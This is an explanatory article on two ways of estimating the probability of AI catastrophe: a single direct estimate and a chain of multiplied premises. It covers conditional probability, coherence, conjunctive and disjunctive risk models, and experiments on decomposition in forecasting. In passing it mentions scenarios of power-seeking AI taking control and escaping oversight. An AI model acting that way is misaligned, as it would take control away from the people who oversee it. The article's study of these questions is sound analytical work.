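# Direct and premise-by-premise estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

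## What are the two ways of estimating the probability of AI catastrophe?

P(doom) is the informal name for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe for humanity. AI researchers, company heads and philosophers have published widely differing estimates. The term usually refers to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but definitions differ. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, but not a world in which AI systems hold political control and people still run their own private lives.

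These numbers express degrees of belief. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards. They distinguish frequentist probability, which is based on how often something has happened, from subjective probability, which measures how strongly someone believes it will happen. A subjective probability still needs reasons, which other people can dispute.

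People estimate the probability of AI catastrophe in two main ways. A *direct estimate*, also called a holistic or gut estimate, is a single judgment about the whole claim. In 2023, for example, a survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes direct estimates of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. However, Amodei was speaking of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which is a broader outcome than the one in the survey.

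*Premise decomposition* means splitting the claim into premises, estimating the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplying those probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this with six premises and reached a probability of about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070.

Both ways predate the current debate about AI. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) compared methods for estimating the probability of human extinction, including "simple elicitation", which means asking people for a number, and Bayesian networks, which break a question into variables and link them by conditional probabilities.

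### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The probability of B given A is the share of A's probability in which B also holds:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule for two premises, and repeating the step gives the rule for three:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

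This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of premises. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 equally likely futures, A holds in 500, B holds in 200 of those 500, and C holds in 50 of those 200. The probability of A is then 50%, the probability of B given A is 40%, and the probability of C given A and B is 25%. Their product is 5%, which matches the 50 futures out of 1,000 in which all three premises hold.

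The rule works even when the premises depend on one another, but the judge must estimate the probability of B only within the futures where A is true, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose B also holds in 20 of the 500 futures without A. B then has a probability of 22% across all 1,000 futures, and a judge who multiplies 50% by 22% gets 11% instead of the correct 20%. This error is one form of what the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a multiplied chain of probabilities comes out too low.

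Cappelen and colleagues explain the same rule with coins. Humanity flips up to four coins, one at a time, and survives if any lands heads. Four tails mean destruction. Each coin may have its own bias. The coins stand for four things that might save humanity: scientific barriers to very powerful AI, a ban on building it, AI systems whose goals leave people unharmed, and oversight good enough to catch the systems whose goals do not. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The probability used for the ban is therefore its chance of working in a world where there is no scientific barrier, rather than its chance of working in general.

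### Coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example of how incoherence can lose someone money. Suppose a person believes both a statement and its denial to degree 0.51, and will pay 51 cents for a bet on each that returns a dollar if it wins. A bookmaker can sell her both bets for $1.02. Exactly one will win, so she loses two cents whatever happens. The entry also gives the general result, known as the Dutch Book theorem, that for any set of betting rates that breaks the axioms of probability, there is a set of bets at those rates that guarantees one side a net loss.

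The chain rule follows from those axioms and the definition of conditional probability. A perfectly coherent judge would therefore reach the same figure by either method, as long as both figures were for the same event. The mathematics is no reason to prefer one method. People disagree about whether a person makes larger errors when estimating one probability for a large claim or when estimating several probabilities for its parts.

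The two methods can lead the same person to different estimates. Suppose someone is considering whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century. She thinks there is a 50% chance that developers build AI systems far more capable than people, and a 40% chance that those systems take control for good if they are built, which she would regard as a catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives 20%. Later a friend asks her directly how likely an AI catastrophe is, and she says 35%.

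Her two answers are consistent if she thinks AI might cause a catastrophe by some other route, such as a weaker system helping a small group release an engineered pathogen. These other routes would have to account for the missing 15 percentage points, all within the 80% of probability where A and B are not both true. That commits her to a 15/80 chance, or nearly 19%, that AI causes a catastrophe if her main story fails. She may find this about right. If she finds it far too high, at least one of her numbers is wrong, but she can't tell which from coherence alone. She could lower the 35%, or raise the product to 35% by changing either B given A to 70% or A to 87.5%. She could also adjust all three numbers a little.

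If she had said 15% when her friend asked, other routes to catastrophe could not have reconciled her two estimates, because the whole claim already includes the route through A and B and so cannot be less probable than that route. A bookmaker who took her figures as prices could sell her a one-dollar bet on A and B together for 20 cents and buy from her a one-dollar bet on any AI catastrophe for 15 cents. She would lose five cents if both bets paid or neither did, and a dollar more if the catastrophe came by another route. So when the premises together are enough for the catastrophe, as they are here, a direct estimate above the product may be coherent, but one below it always involves a mistake.

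### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

How much probability the other routes can carry depends on the shape of the argument. A conjunctive argument needs all of several things to be true. Its conclusion can be no more probable than the least probable of them. A disjunctive argument needs only one of several things to be true, and its conclusion is at least as probable as the most probable of them. For two routes the exact rule is:

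P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction stops futures in which both routes occur from counting twice.

EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* cites Carlsmith's report as a conjunctive model of AI risk and the views of Nate Soares, who thinks that any of several conditions could bring about the catastrophe, as a disjunctive one. The same entry calls both types simplifications, since a disaster might follow if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a formula of this mixed kind:

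p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. After a takeover, doom can occur at a third branching, with probability p₃, or, if humanity survives that, at a fourth, with probability p₄. Humanity survives both only if the AI is well aligned and corrigible, meaning roughly that people can still correct it. To get the total probability of doom, multiply the probabilities along each path and add the two results. There is no overlap to subtract, because the factor (1 − p₃) limits the second path to futures in which the first did not occur.

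*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes two routes to catastrophe. In one, a hazardous use or failure of AI spreads, intervention fails, and then recovery fails. The other does not look like a chain of disasters: people hand authority to AI systems, gradually lose meaningful influence, and eventually have no realistic way to take it back. Preventing a step in one route leaves the other open. Sienicki and Sienicki assign no probability to either route and use the steps only to show where an argument needs evidence.

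Whether a risk counts as conjunctive also depends on how many projects are considered. The forum post *ai doom is not only disjunctive* argues that the risk from any single project to build artificial general intelligence is conjunctive and fairly low, while the risk from all such projects over time is disjunctive and therefore higher. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe and fifty projects go ahead independently. The chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The total would be lower if the projects shared the same techniques and safeguards, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

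Whether AI risk is called conjunctive or disjunctive also depends on which outcome is being described. In Cappelen and colleagues' account, doom is conjunctive because every layer of protection must fail, and survival is disjunctive because one layer is enough. They prefer to describe survival because they think accounts of destruction invite the complaint that they are speculative, but the ways humanity might survive are open to the same complaint. Both descriptions use the same model and the same probabilities, so readers can learn very little about the size of the risk from the label.

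### Tacit evidence and missing outcomes

Tacit evidence is information that influences a person's judgment but that the person cannot fully state. For example, an experienced nurse may think that a patient is getting worse before she can point to a symptom. In the AI case, Carlsmith mentions a "background sense" that visions of the future like the one he presents will generally be wrong. Philosophers commonly hold that a probability should rest on all the evidence a person has (the requirement of total evidence), which includes tacit evidence. A direct estimate can in principle reflect all of it, but an outsider cannot tell whether it did or whether the person was merely in a gloomy mood. Someone who works through premises has to decide where a hunch belongs. The hunch may fit none of the premises and be left out, or it may influence the estimate for every premise and be counted several times.

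For ordinary forecasts, researchers could use outcomes to test which method works better. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many different days, they can check whether it rained on about 30% of them. They can also compute a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. To compare the two methods, they could have one group forecast a few hundred questions directly and another forecast the same questions premise by premise, then compare the groups' scores.

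There is no such series for existential catastrophes. Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, remarked that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that nobody can learn from an existential failure and then put in better safeguards. Survival would also be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose that one forecaster gives a 5% probability of catastrophe this century, another gives 35%, and no catastrophe occurs. The first gets the better score, but the result favours that forecaster by a factor of less than one and a half, because the first gave survival a 95% chance and the second gave it 65%.

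Researchers also can't estimate the probability of AI catastrophe from the historical record. They can do this for asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, using how often these have happened. But the most severe global catastrophes have never happened, so data on past events cannot quantify them, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Beard and colleagues add a complication called the "anthropic shadow". If a catastrophe this severe had happened earlier, nobody would be here to record it, so the absence of one from the record is partly due to the fact that people are here to read it.

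Splitting the claim into premises helps a little, because some of them may be easier to check than the whole. Several researchers have multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure to estimate the risk of a pandemic from experiments that make influenza more dangerous. But two of the estimates that Beard and colleagues describe used the same simple model for the same risk and differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. With AI, we may well learn whether an early premise about capabilities was true. Later premises are harder to score, because a forecast that assumes A is true can't be scored if A turns out false, and the last premise is the catastrophe itself.

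Close agreement among estimates does not show that they are accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the question from the 2023 survey to language models. Their mean answer was 10.2%. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the human researchers. The models' closer agreement may only mean that they learned from much the same text. Their answers also rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive, and there is no outcome that could show which figure is closer to the truth.

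## When does splitting a quantity into parts make estimates more accurate?

Nobody can check estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe against outcomes, but researchers have compared direct estimates with estimates built from parts on questions with known answers. They asked people to estimate quantities such as a year's tobacco production, either in a single guess or by estimating parts and combining them, and then checked both kinds of estimate against an almanac. Estimating a quantity differs from judging a probability, but in both cases multiplying the parts also multiplies their errors.

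### The first experiment

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school. A random half of each class answered up to five questions directly. The other half answered several smaller questions for each one, and the researchers calculated an answer from these. Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the smaller questions without knowing the true answers, and chose parts that people were likely to know something about.

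One question was how many packs of Polaroid colour film people used in the United States in 1970. Students in the direct group simply wrote down a number. The others estimated the country's population, the size of the average family, the percentage of families that owned a camera, the percentage of those families that owned a Polaroid, the number of packs each Polaroid owner used, and the percentage of the film that was colour. Suppose a student answers 200 million people, 4 to a family, 70%, 30%, 4 packs and 80%. The calculation is then:

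200 million ÷ 4 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 4 × 0.80 = 33.6 million

The true figure was 51 million. Armstrong and colleagues measured errors with what later papers call the *error ratio*, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect answer has a ratio of 1. This student's is 51/33.6, or about 1.5. A student who directly guessed 5 million would have a ratio of 10.2, and so would one who guessed 520 million. The ratio is the same for guesses that are too high or too low by the same factor, and it can be compared across questions about film and tobacco.

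The researchers ran the experiment on three sets of classes. The median error ratio for the film question was 21.1 for direct answers and 2.1 for split ones in the first set, 10.2 and 7.0 in the second, and 5.1 and 2.7 in the third. Across all the questions, splitting did significantly better in nine of 13 such comparisons and worse in only one, by a trivial margin. Cash prizes for accuracy made no visible difference.

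Splitting helped most where the students knew least. Almost everyone could estimate the number of American families fairly well, and splitting barely improved those estimates. The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards advertising chewing gum Philadelphia high-school students had sent to a contest to win a rock concert for their school. The answer was 66.5 million. Splitting cut the median error ratio from 831 to 148 in one set of classes and from 351 to 185 in another, so the typical split answer was much better than the typical direct one but still too inaccurate to be useful.

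Splitting also made very large errors less common. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split estimates.

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, asked five groups 16 questions, such as how many people American hospitals employ, and gave each group a different amount of help. The first group had no help. The second listed the factors they thought relevant before answering, and the third also estimated each factor on their list. The other two groups estimated parts that the researchers had chosen. One of these groups then reached a final answer however they liked, while the other followed instructions for combining the parts. In general, people who received more structure gave more accurate answers and agreed more with one another.

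### Large answers and small ones

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting helped only when the answer was a very large number and people were unsure of it, though by this point the habit looked low-risk. They thought that people with no feel for such numbers tend to guess something more moderate. In their own field, for example, a misprint in the 1975 article gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

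MacGregor and Armstrong first re-examined the 1988 data. For the six questions whose answers had more than seven digits and on which people disagreed widely, the median error ratio was 99.3 for direct estimates and 3.0 for split ones. For five questions with smaller answers and less disagreement, it was 1.8 for direct estimates and 2.3 for split ones. This is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, because they chose the seven-digit cut-off partly to divide the questions evenly, and five of the 16 questions fell into neither group.

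They then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in the University of Oregon's student newspaper. They randomly assigned people to estimate directly or by parts, and collected 1,078 estimates on 10 problems. The table gives the geometric mean of the error ratios for each problem, which limits the influence of a few enormous errors.

| Problem | Correct answer | Direct | Split |
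|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
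| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting gave more accurate estimates on five of the six problems with large answers and less accurate ones on three of the four with small answers. The pattern is less clear for individual problems. Only three of the five gains on large answers (area, accidents and wheat) were statistically significant. Splitting did significantly worse only on Argentine immigration, and it did significantly better on the coin problem, even though direct estimates there had the second-smallest error of all.

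MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large problems as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the error ratio for direct estimates by the ratio for split estimates gives a median improvement of about fourfold. By the same calculation, splitting made the error on the small problems about one and a half times as large.

Splitting worked especially well for estimates of the area of the United States. The middle half of the direct guesses ranged from about 10,000 to 2 million square miles, all too low. The middle half of the split estimates ranged from about 2.5 million to 5.8 million square miles, which includes the true value.

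Splitting helped people avoid very large errors, but it did not produce more answers that were nearly right. Over all ten problems, 10.9% of the direct estimates came within 10% of the truth, compared with 9.0% of the split ones. Both groups were far too confident. The direct estimators expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, and those who split the problems expected 32.6%.

### Three conditions for useful splitting

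MacGregor and Armstrong set out three conditions under which splitting should help:

- The whole quantity is hard to estimate.
- People make smaller relative errors on the parts than on the whole.
- The errors on different parts do not have a strong positive correlation, meaning that they do not tend to go in the same direction.

The last condition matters because errors multiply. If the estimates of two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the errors nearly cancel and the product is only 4% too low (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

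The more parts there are, the more it matters whether their errors are independent. Suppose there are six parts and people are typically wrong by a factor of two on each. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2^√6, or 5.5, because independent errors combine by the square root of their number on a logarithmic scale. If all six errors go the same way, the product will be wrong by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. Someone whose direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 20 would do better to split the problem if the errors are independent, and to guess directly if they all go the same way.

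The question about immigrants from Argentina failed these tests. The true figure was 2,800 a year. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, while the middle half of the split estimates ran from about 4,000 to 550,000, so at least three quarters of the people who split the problem guessed too high. MacGregor and Armstrong found that people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the whole, so the parts were no easier to estimate. The errors in the parts were also not independent.

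One of the parts was the population of the United States, and the median estimate of it was wrong by a factor of almost two. The bigger difficulty was that the remaining parts had to amount to a share of one in 90,000 to get from about 250 million people to 2,800 immigrants, and few people have any feeling for a share that small. Splitting thus introduced extreme numbers into a problem that had none. World wheat production, by contrast, met all three conditions, and splitting cut the error ratio from 45.7 to 6.9.

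Researchers can partly check the conditions without knowing the answer. MacGregor and Armstrong advise trying both methods on a group of people and using direct estimates if they agree with each other more closely than the estimates built from parts. In a rough test of this advice using their published figures, the method whose middle half of estimates covered a narrower range was also more accurate on nine of the ten problems. They wrote the advice after seeing these results, so hindsight may explain some of its success.

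The exception was car accidents. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million, a narrower range in proportion than that of the split estimates, but the true number was 24.1 million. People agreed because they shared the same wrong idea. (The spread of the split estimates implies an average error ratio of at least 2.7, so the published 1.86 may be a slip, but splitting wins easily with either figure.)

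### Later evidence

*Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) had already found that splitting had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's middle estimates of almanac quantities. Some people judged the quantity directly, some used a split that the experimenters supplied, and some devised their own. They also gave a range of possible values with probabilities attached. Splitting did not improve calibration, meaning how often the true values fell where people's stated probabilities implied they should.

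Splitting did change the direction of the errors. People who judged directly tended to guess too low, and many true values were above the number they had given only a 1% chance of being too low. People who split the problem tended to guess too high, and many true values were below the number they had given only a 1% chance of being too high. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, and the experimenters even gave them the US population. Finding the parts easier to estimate therefore doesn't guarantee that their product will be more accurate.

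MacGregor (2001), in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, advises forecasters to split a quantity mainly when it is highly uncertain, and only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. He also suggests collecting several estimates, or splitting the same problem in several ways, and combining the results. He warns that estimates made by multiplying parts are especially sensitive to correlated errors. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, report that his review covered 15 tests from three studies and found that splitting reduced error by 42% when uncertainty was high.

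The evidence comes from few experiments and few researchers. MacGregor or Armstrong took part in all three experiments that favour splitting, while Henrion and colleagues, a separate team, found no benefit in theirs. However, MacGregor and Armstrong cite one other experiment, by Hora and colleagues, in which splitting gave better estimates of three large quantities.

Little later work has tested whether splitting helps. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised by how few studies over the previous 25 years had compared splitting with a control group. The main exceptions were studies of time series, such as monthly sales figures. Forecasters did better when they estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately, or the effects of several special events one by one. The post points out that this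 is quite unlike multiplying the probabilities of several premises, as Carlsmith did in his report on power-seeking AI.

### Do the findings apply to AI catastrophe?

The older experiments resemble premise-by-premise estimation more closely than the time series do. In the film question, students estimated what share of families owned cameras and then what share of those families owned a Polaroid. Similarly, a judge who follows the chain rule estimates the share of possible futures in which the first premise holds, then the share of those futures in which the second also holds, and so on.

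But the students knew many families, so they could think of their relatives and neighbours and count the cameras. Nobody has experience of a future with very capable AI, and a judge who is unsure of a premise can't replace the guess with a census figure. Lawrence and colleagues mention a warning by Goodwin and Wright that splitting may reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole. Some premises about AI may be like that. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a hard question, but it may be easier to think about than whether AI systems would seek power in a world where people had built them, had reasons to deploy them and had failed to make them safe.

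The people in the 1975 and 1994 experiments were also given the parts, whereas Carlsmith had to choose his own premises. There is only limited evidence on whether this matters. In a small trial by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 people who devised their own splits did worse on both questions than 11 who were given one, but the differences were not statistically significant. Henrion and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between self-made and supplied splits. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to build splits for checking an estimate that someone else had given them. The splits were complete and useful, but wrong facts in them could seriously bias the result.

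Someone who puts new numbers on Carlsmith's premises is more like the students, because someone else chose the parts. But the researchers in 1975 chose parts that people had fairly good general information about, while an author who splits an argument about AI chooses the premises the argument needs, whether or not anyone can estimate them well.

A worse problem with the advice to split when the answer is extreme is that MacGregor and Armstrong tested it only on large numbers. They say in a footnote that very small numbers could also count as extreme, such as the one-in-100-million chance that an American will die of botulism next year. They expected people to guess too high in such cases. Green and colleagues also recommend splitting for both very small and very large numbers.

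If the true probability of an AI catastrophe is one in a million, it is extreme, and the median answer of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is the sort of exaggeration that MacGregor and Armstrong would predict. If the true probability is 20%, it is not extreme, and the experiments give no reason to expect splitting to help. People would therefore have to decide roughly how large the risk is before they could use the rule to choose a method for estimating it.

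MacGregor and Armstrong avoided this circularity by treating a number as extreme if the highest quarter of guesses, on average, had seven or more digits. This worked because people's guesses had about the right number of digits. A similar test on the survey answers would probably class the risk as ordinary, but anyone who believes the risk is one in a million thinks those answers are of the wrong order of magnitude.

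Whether a quantity counts as "extreme" depends on the units. MacGregor and Armstrong note that a distance in miles becomes a much larger number in inches, but they did not resolve this problem. Similarly, a probability can be stated as the chance of catastrophe or the chance of survival. If the true chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the chance of survival is 99.9999%. An estimate of 5% for catastrophe is then too high by a factor of 50,000, while the equivalent estimate of 95% for survival is too low by a factor of only about 1.05.

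The three conditions are more useful here than the rule about large numbers, because they do not depend on the answer. The wide disagreement in the 2023 survey shows that the probability of AI catastrophe is hard to estimate. Researchers could investigate whether the premises are easier to estimate by asking many people for estimates of both the probability and the premises, then comparing how much they disagree on each. The car-accident problem is a reason to treat the result with caution, since people may agree about AI because they share the same mistaken picture of it.

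The condition about correlated errors is the hardest to meet. The size of a family and the popularity of Polaroid cameras are nearly unrelated, so a student who overestimated one might well have underestimated the other. But estimates for the premises about AI all depend on the same few beliefs, such as how fast the technology will advance and how competently people will respond to its dangers. Someone who is too relaxed about these will tend to underestimate the probability of every premise. If the estimates for six premises are each a fifth too low, their product will be about 5% when the true probability is 20%.

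## Does splitting help with the probability of an event?

Estimates in a long chain of premises can contain random errors as well as errors that all go in the same direction. A judge might put the same premise at 50% one day and 65% the next without having learned anything in between. This random error builds up when the judge multiplies several estimates.

The correct probability of an event can't be looked up, so the "true" probability here means the one that the judge's evidence supports, and an error is any difference from it.

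### How random errors build up

Logarithms make the calculation easier, because multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms. The log error of an estimate is the logarithm of the estimate divided by the true probability. Let s be the standard deviation of the log error on each premise, which is roughly the size of a typical error. If there are n premises and their errors are independent, the product's log error has a standard deviation of:

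s√n

If each pair of errors instead has a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, the standard deviation becomes:

s√(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

This comes from the usual rule for the variance of a sum (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). Each of the n premises contributes s², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of premises contributes rs².

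Splitting the claim into six premises reduces random error only if s is small enough compared with D, the typical log error of the same judge's direct estimate of the whole claim. The last column of the table gives the limit for a judge whose direct estimates are typically wrong by a factor of four.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Typical error of the product | Splitting wins if s is below | Largest typical error allowed on each premise |
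|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.45s | 0.41D | a factor of 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 4.58s | 0.22D | a factor of 1.35 |
| 1 | 6s | 0.17D | a factor of 1.26 |

If the errors are independent, splitting helps only when the typical error on each premise is less than half the typical error on the whole claim. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, it must be less than a quarter.

The limit for independent errors is easier to meet than it looks, because no probability can exceed 100%. If the true probability of a premise is 60%, a judge who is wrong by a factor of 1.76 must have said 34%, since an overestimate of that size would be 106%. Few people would often be that far off. A direct estimate of a small probability has much more room for error, since someone could easily say 1% or 20% when the true figure is 5%. So splitting a small probability into six moderate ones looks promising when the errors are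 independent. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the judge must typically stay between about 44% and 81% on a premise whose true probability is 60%, and many people would not manage that on an unfamiliar question.

This comparison also favours splitting by setting six judgments against one. Six people could instead each give a direct estimate, and the geometric mean of their answers would usually have a smaller random error than a single answer. If the errors in their estimates are as strongly correlated as the errors in the six premises, splitting is more accurate only when s is below D/6, however strong that correlation is. Someone whose direct estimates are typically wrong by a factor of four would then have to be within a factor of about 1.26 on each premise.

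A reader's comment on *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* points out that every split ends in parts that nobody splits further. A judge estimates those parts directly, and so has to decide how far to split. Replacing one premise with two reduces random error only if each new premise has less than about 71% of the old one's typical log error when the new errors are uncorrelated, or less than about 58% when they have a correlation of 0.5.

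### Splitting by scenario

Some of the research concerns another kind of split. Instead of listing steps that must all happen, the judge chooses a related event, estimates the probability of the outcome with and without it, and takes a weighted average:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

For example, a builder wants to know how likely she is to finish a house late. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the timber will arrive late. If it does, she gives a 60% chance of finishing late, and if it does not, 20%. The weighted average is 40%. Suppose each of her three estimates has an independent error of about 10 percentage points. The error in the result is then about 8 points:

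√((0.5 × 10)² + (0.5 × 10)² + (0.4 × 10)²) ≈ 8.1

The first two terms come from her estimates of finishing late with and without the delay. The third comes from her estimate for the timber, whose effect is proportional to the gap between 60% and 20%. If a direct estimate would also have been wrong by about 10 points, splitting has helped a little. But if she is an optimist and her errors on the first two estimates rise and fall together, the error in the result is nearly 11 points and splitting no longer helps.

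A chain of premises is the special case in which the outcome cannot happen if B is false, so the second half of the formula is zero. The product's error can then be small in percentage points but large relative to the estimate. For example, six premises of 60%, each with an independent error of 10 points, give a product of 4.7% with an error of about 2 points, or around 40% of the estimate. The relative error matters more for people who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

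Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, expressed the random error of a split estimate in terms of the characteristics of its parts, and compared that error with the error of a direct estimate. They treated splitting as a way to control error, with a benefit that depends on the parts.

The builder could also use more than two scenarios, such as timber arriving on time, a week late or a month late. Andradóttir and Bier (1997), in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, studied how many to use. Their analysis of the average of an unknown quantity also covers probabilities, because a probability is the average of a quantity that equals 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not.

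Earlier analyses had assumed that adding scenarios would not change how precise each estimate was or how informative the split was. Andradóttir and Bier called this assumption unreasonable and, for some of these properties, mathematically impossible. With 20 scenarios, the average probability of a scenario is 5%, so a judge cannot underestimate each one by 10 points. They modelled how precision and informativeness might change as the number of scenarios grows. In some cases splitting never helped, in others it always helped, and in others it helped only near a particular number of scenarios. A judge therefore cannot use the theory to decide whether to split unless she knows how good her estimates of the parts are.

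### Experiments on people's probability judgments

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested scenario splitting in two experiments with graduate business students. They compared direct answers to 32 general-knowledge questions with answers calculated from conditional probabilities. They measured consistency by giving the students the same questionnaire a second time, and accuracy with a quadratic score like the Brier score.

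The split estimates were more consistent and more accurate. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attributed this to combining several estimates mathematically, which reduced random error and made extreme answers less common. The second effect follows from the formula, since a weighted average always lies between the two conditional probabilities. An overconfident student who would have answered 95% directly gets a lower figure unless at least one of the conditional probabilities is that high.

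That second benefit does not apply to a chain of premises, because multiplying moves the answer towards zero, not towards the middle. Six premises at 80% each multiply to 26%. Multiplying would correct someone whose direct estimates of small probabilities were too high, but it would increase the error of someone whose estimates were already too low.

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, ran a test closer to premise decomposition. They asked 36 students to forecast real events, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar within two months. The students gave probabilities for single events, for some events assuming others happened, and for compound events, such as two events both happening. The researchers then calculated the compound probabilities from the other estimates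 and compared them with the students' direct answers.

The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and they had no better resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happened from events that did not. The students also judged compound events about as well as single ones. If that is generally true, the formula for random error explains why splitting failed. Under that formula, splitting reduces error only when the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

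A later review by Wright, Bolger and Rowe, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (2009), uses playing cards to explain why people expect splitting to work. Most people can see that the chance of drawing an ace from a full pack is 4 in 52, and that the chance of drawing a second is then 3 in 51. Few can multiply the two in their heads to get about 0.45%. Splitting works well here because the parts are easy to estimate and a calculator can do the multiplication. Someone forecasting the value of the pound has trouble estimating the parts themselves, which a calculator can't help with.

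They suggest that another reason for the result may be that the students thought about the events differently from the researchers, so the parts they had to judge were not the ones they would have found easiest. The review therefore recommends letting people split a problem in their own way.

Calculating a compound probability from its parts makes the figures coherent, but neither the 1988 study nor one that Wright and others published in 1994 found that more coherent people were better calibrated. Wright, Bolger and Rowe compare coherent but inaccurate judgments to the measurements from a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long, which are consistent but all wrong. They still advise analysts to make judgments coherent when nothing else is possible, for example when the events are so far in the future that nobody can check the forecasts. Estimates of AI catastrophe fit that description,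 so on this view the reason to split them is coherence rather than a demonstrated gain in accuracy.

The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Kleinmuntz and colleagues averaged over scenarios, asked questions with known answers, and used an overall accuracy score. Wright and colleagues multiplied probabilities, among other calculations, asked about the future, and measured calibration and resolution. Their study also had only 36 students, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from splitting.

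The experiments by Hora and colleagues, Henrion and colleagues, and MacGregor and Armstrong dealt with quantities, so they do not settle what happens when people multiply the probabilities of events.

Of these studies, the one by Wright and colleagues is the most relevant to AI estimates, because it used conditional probabilities for real future events. Its relevance is still limited, since the students forecast only the next few months.

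### The choice of rule for combining the parts

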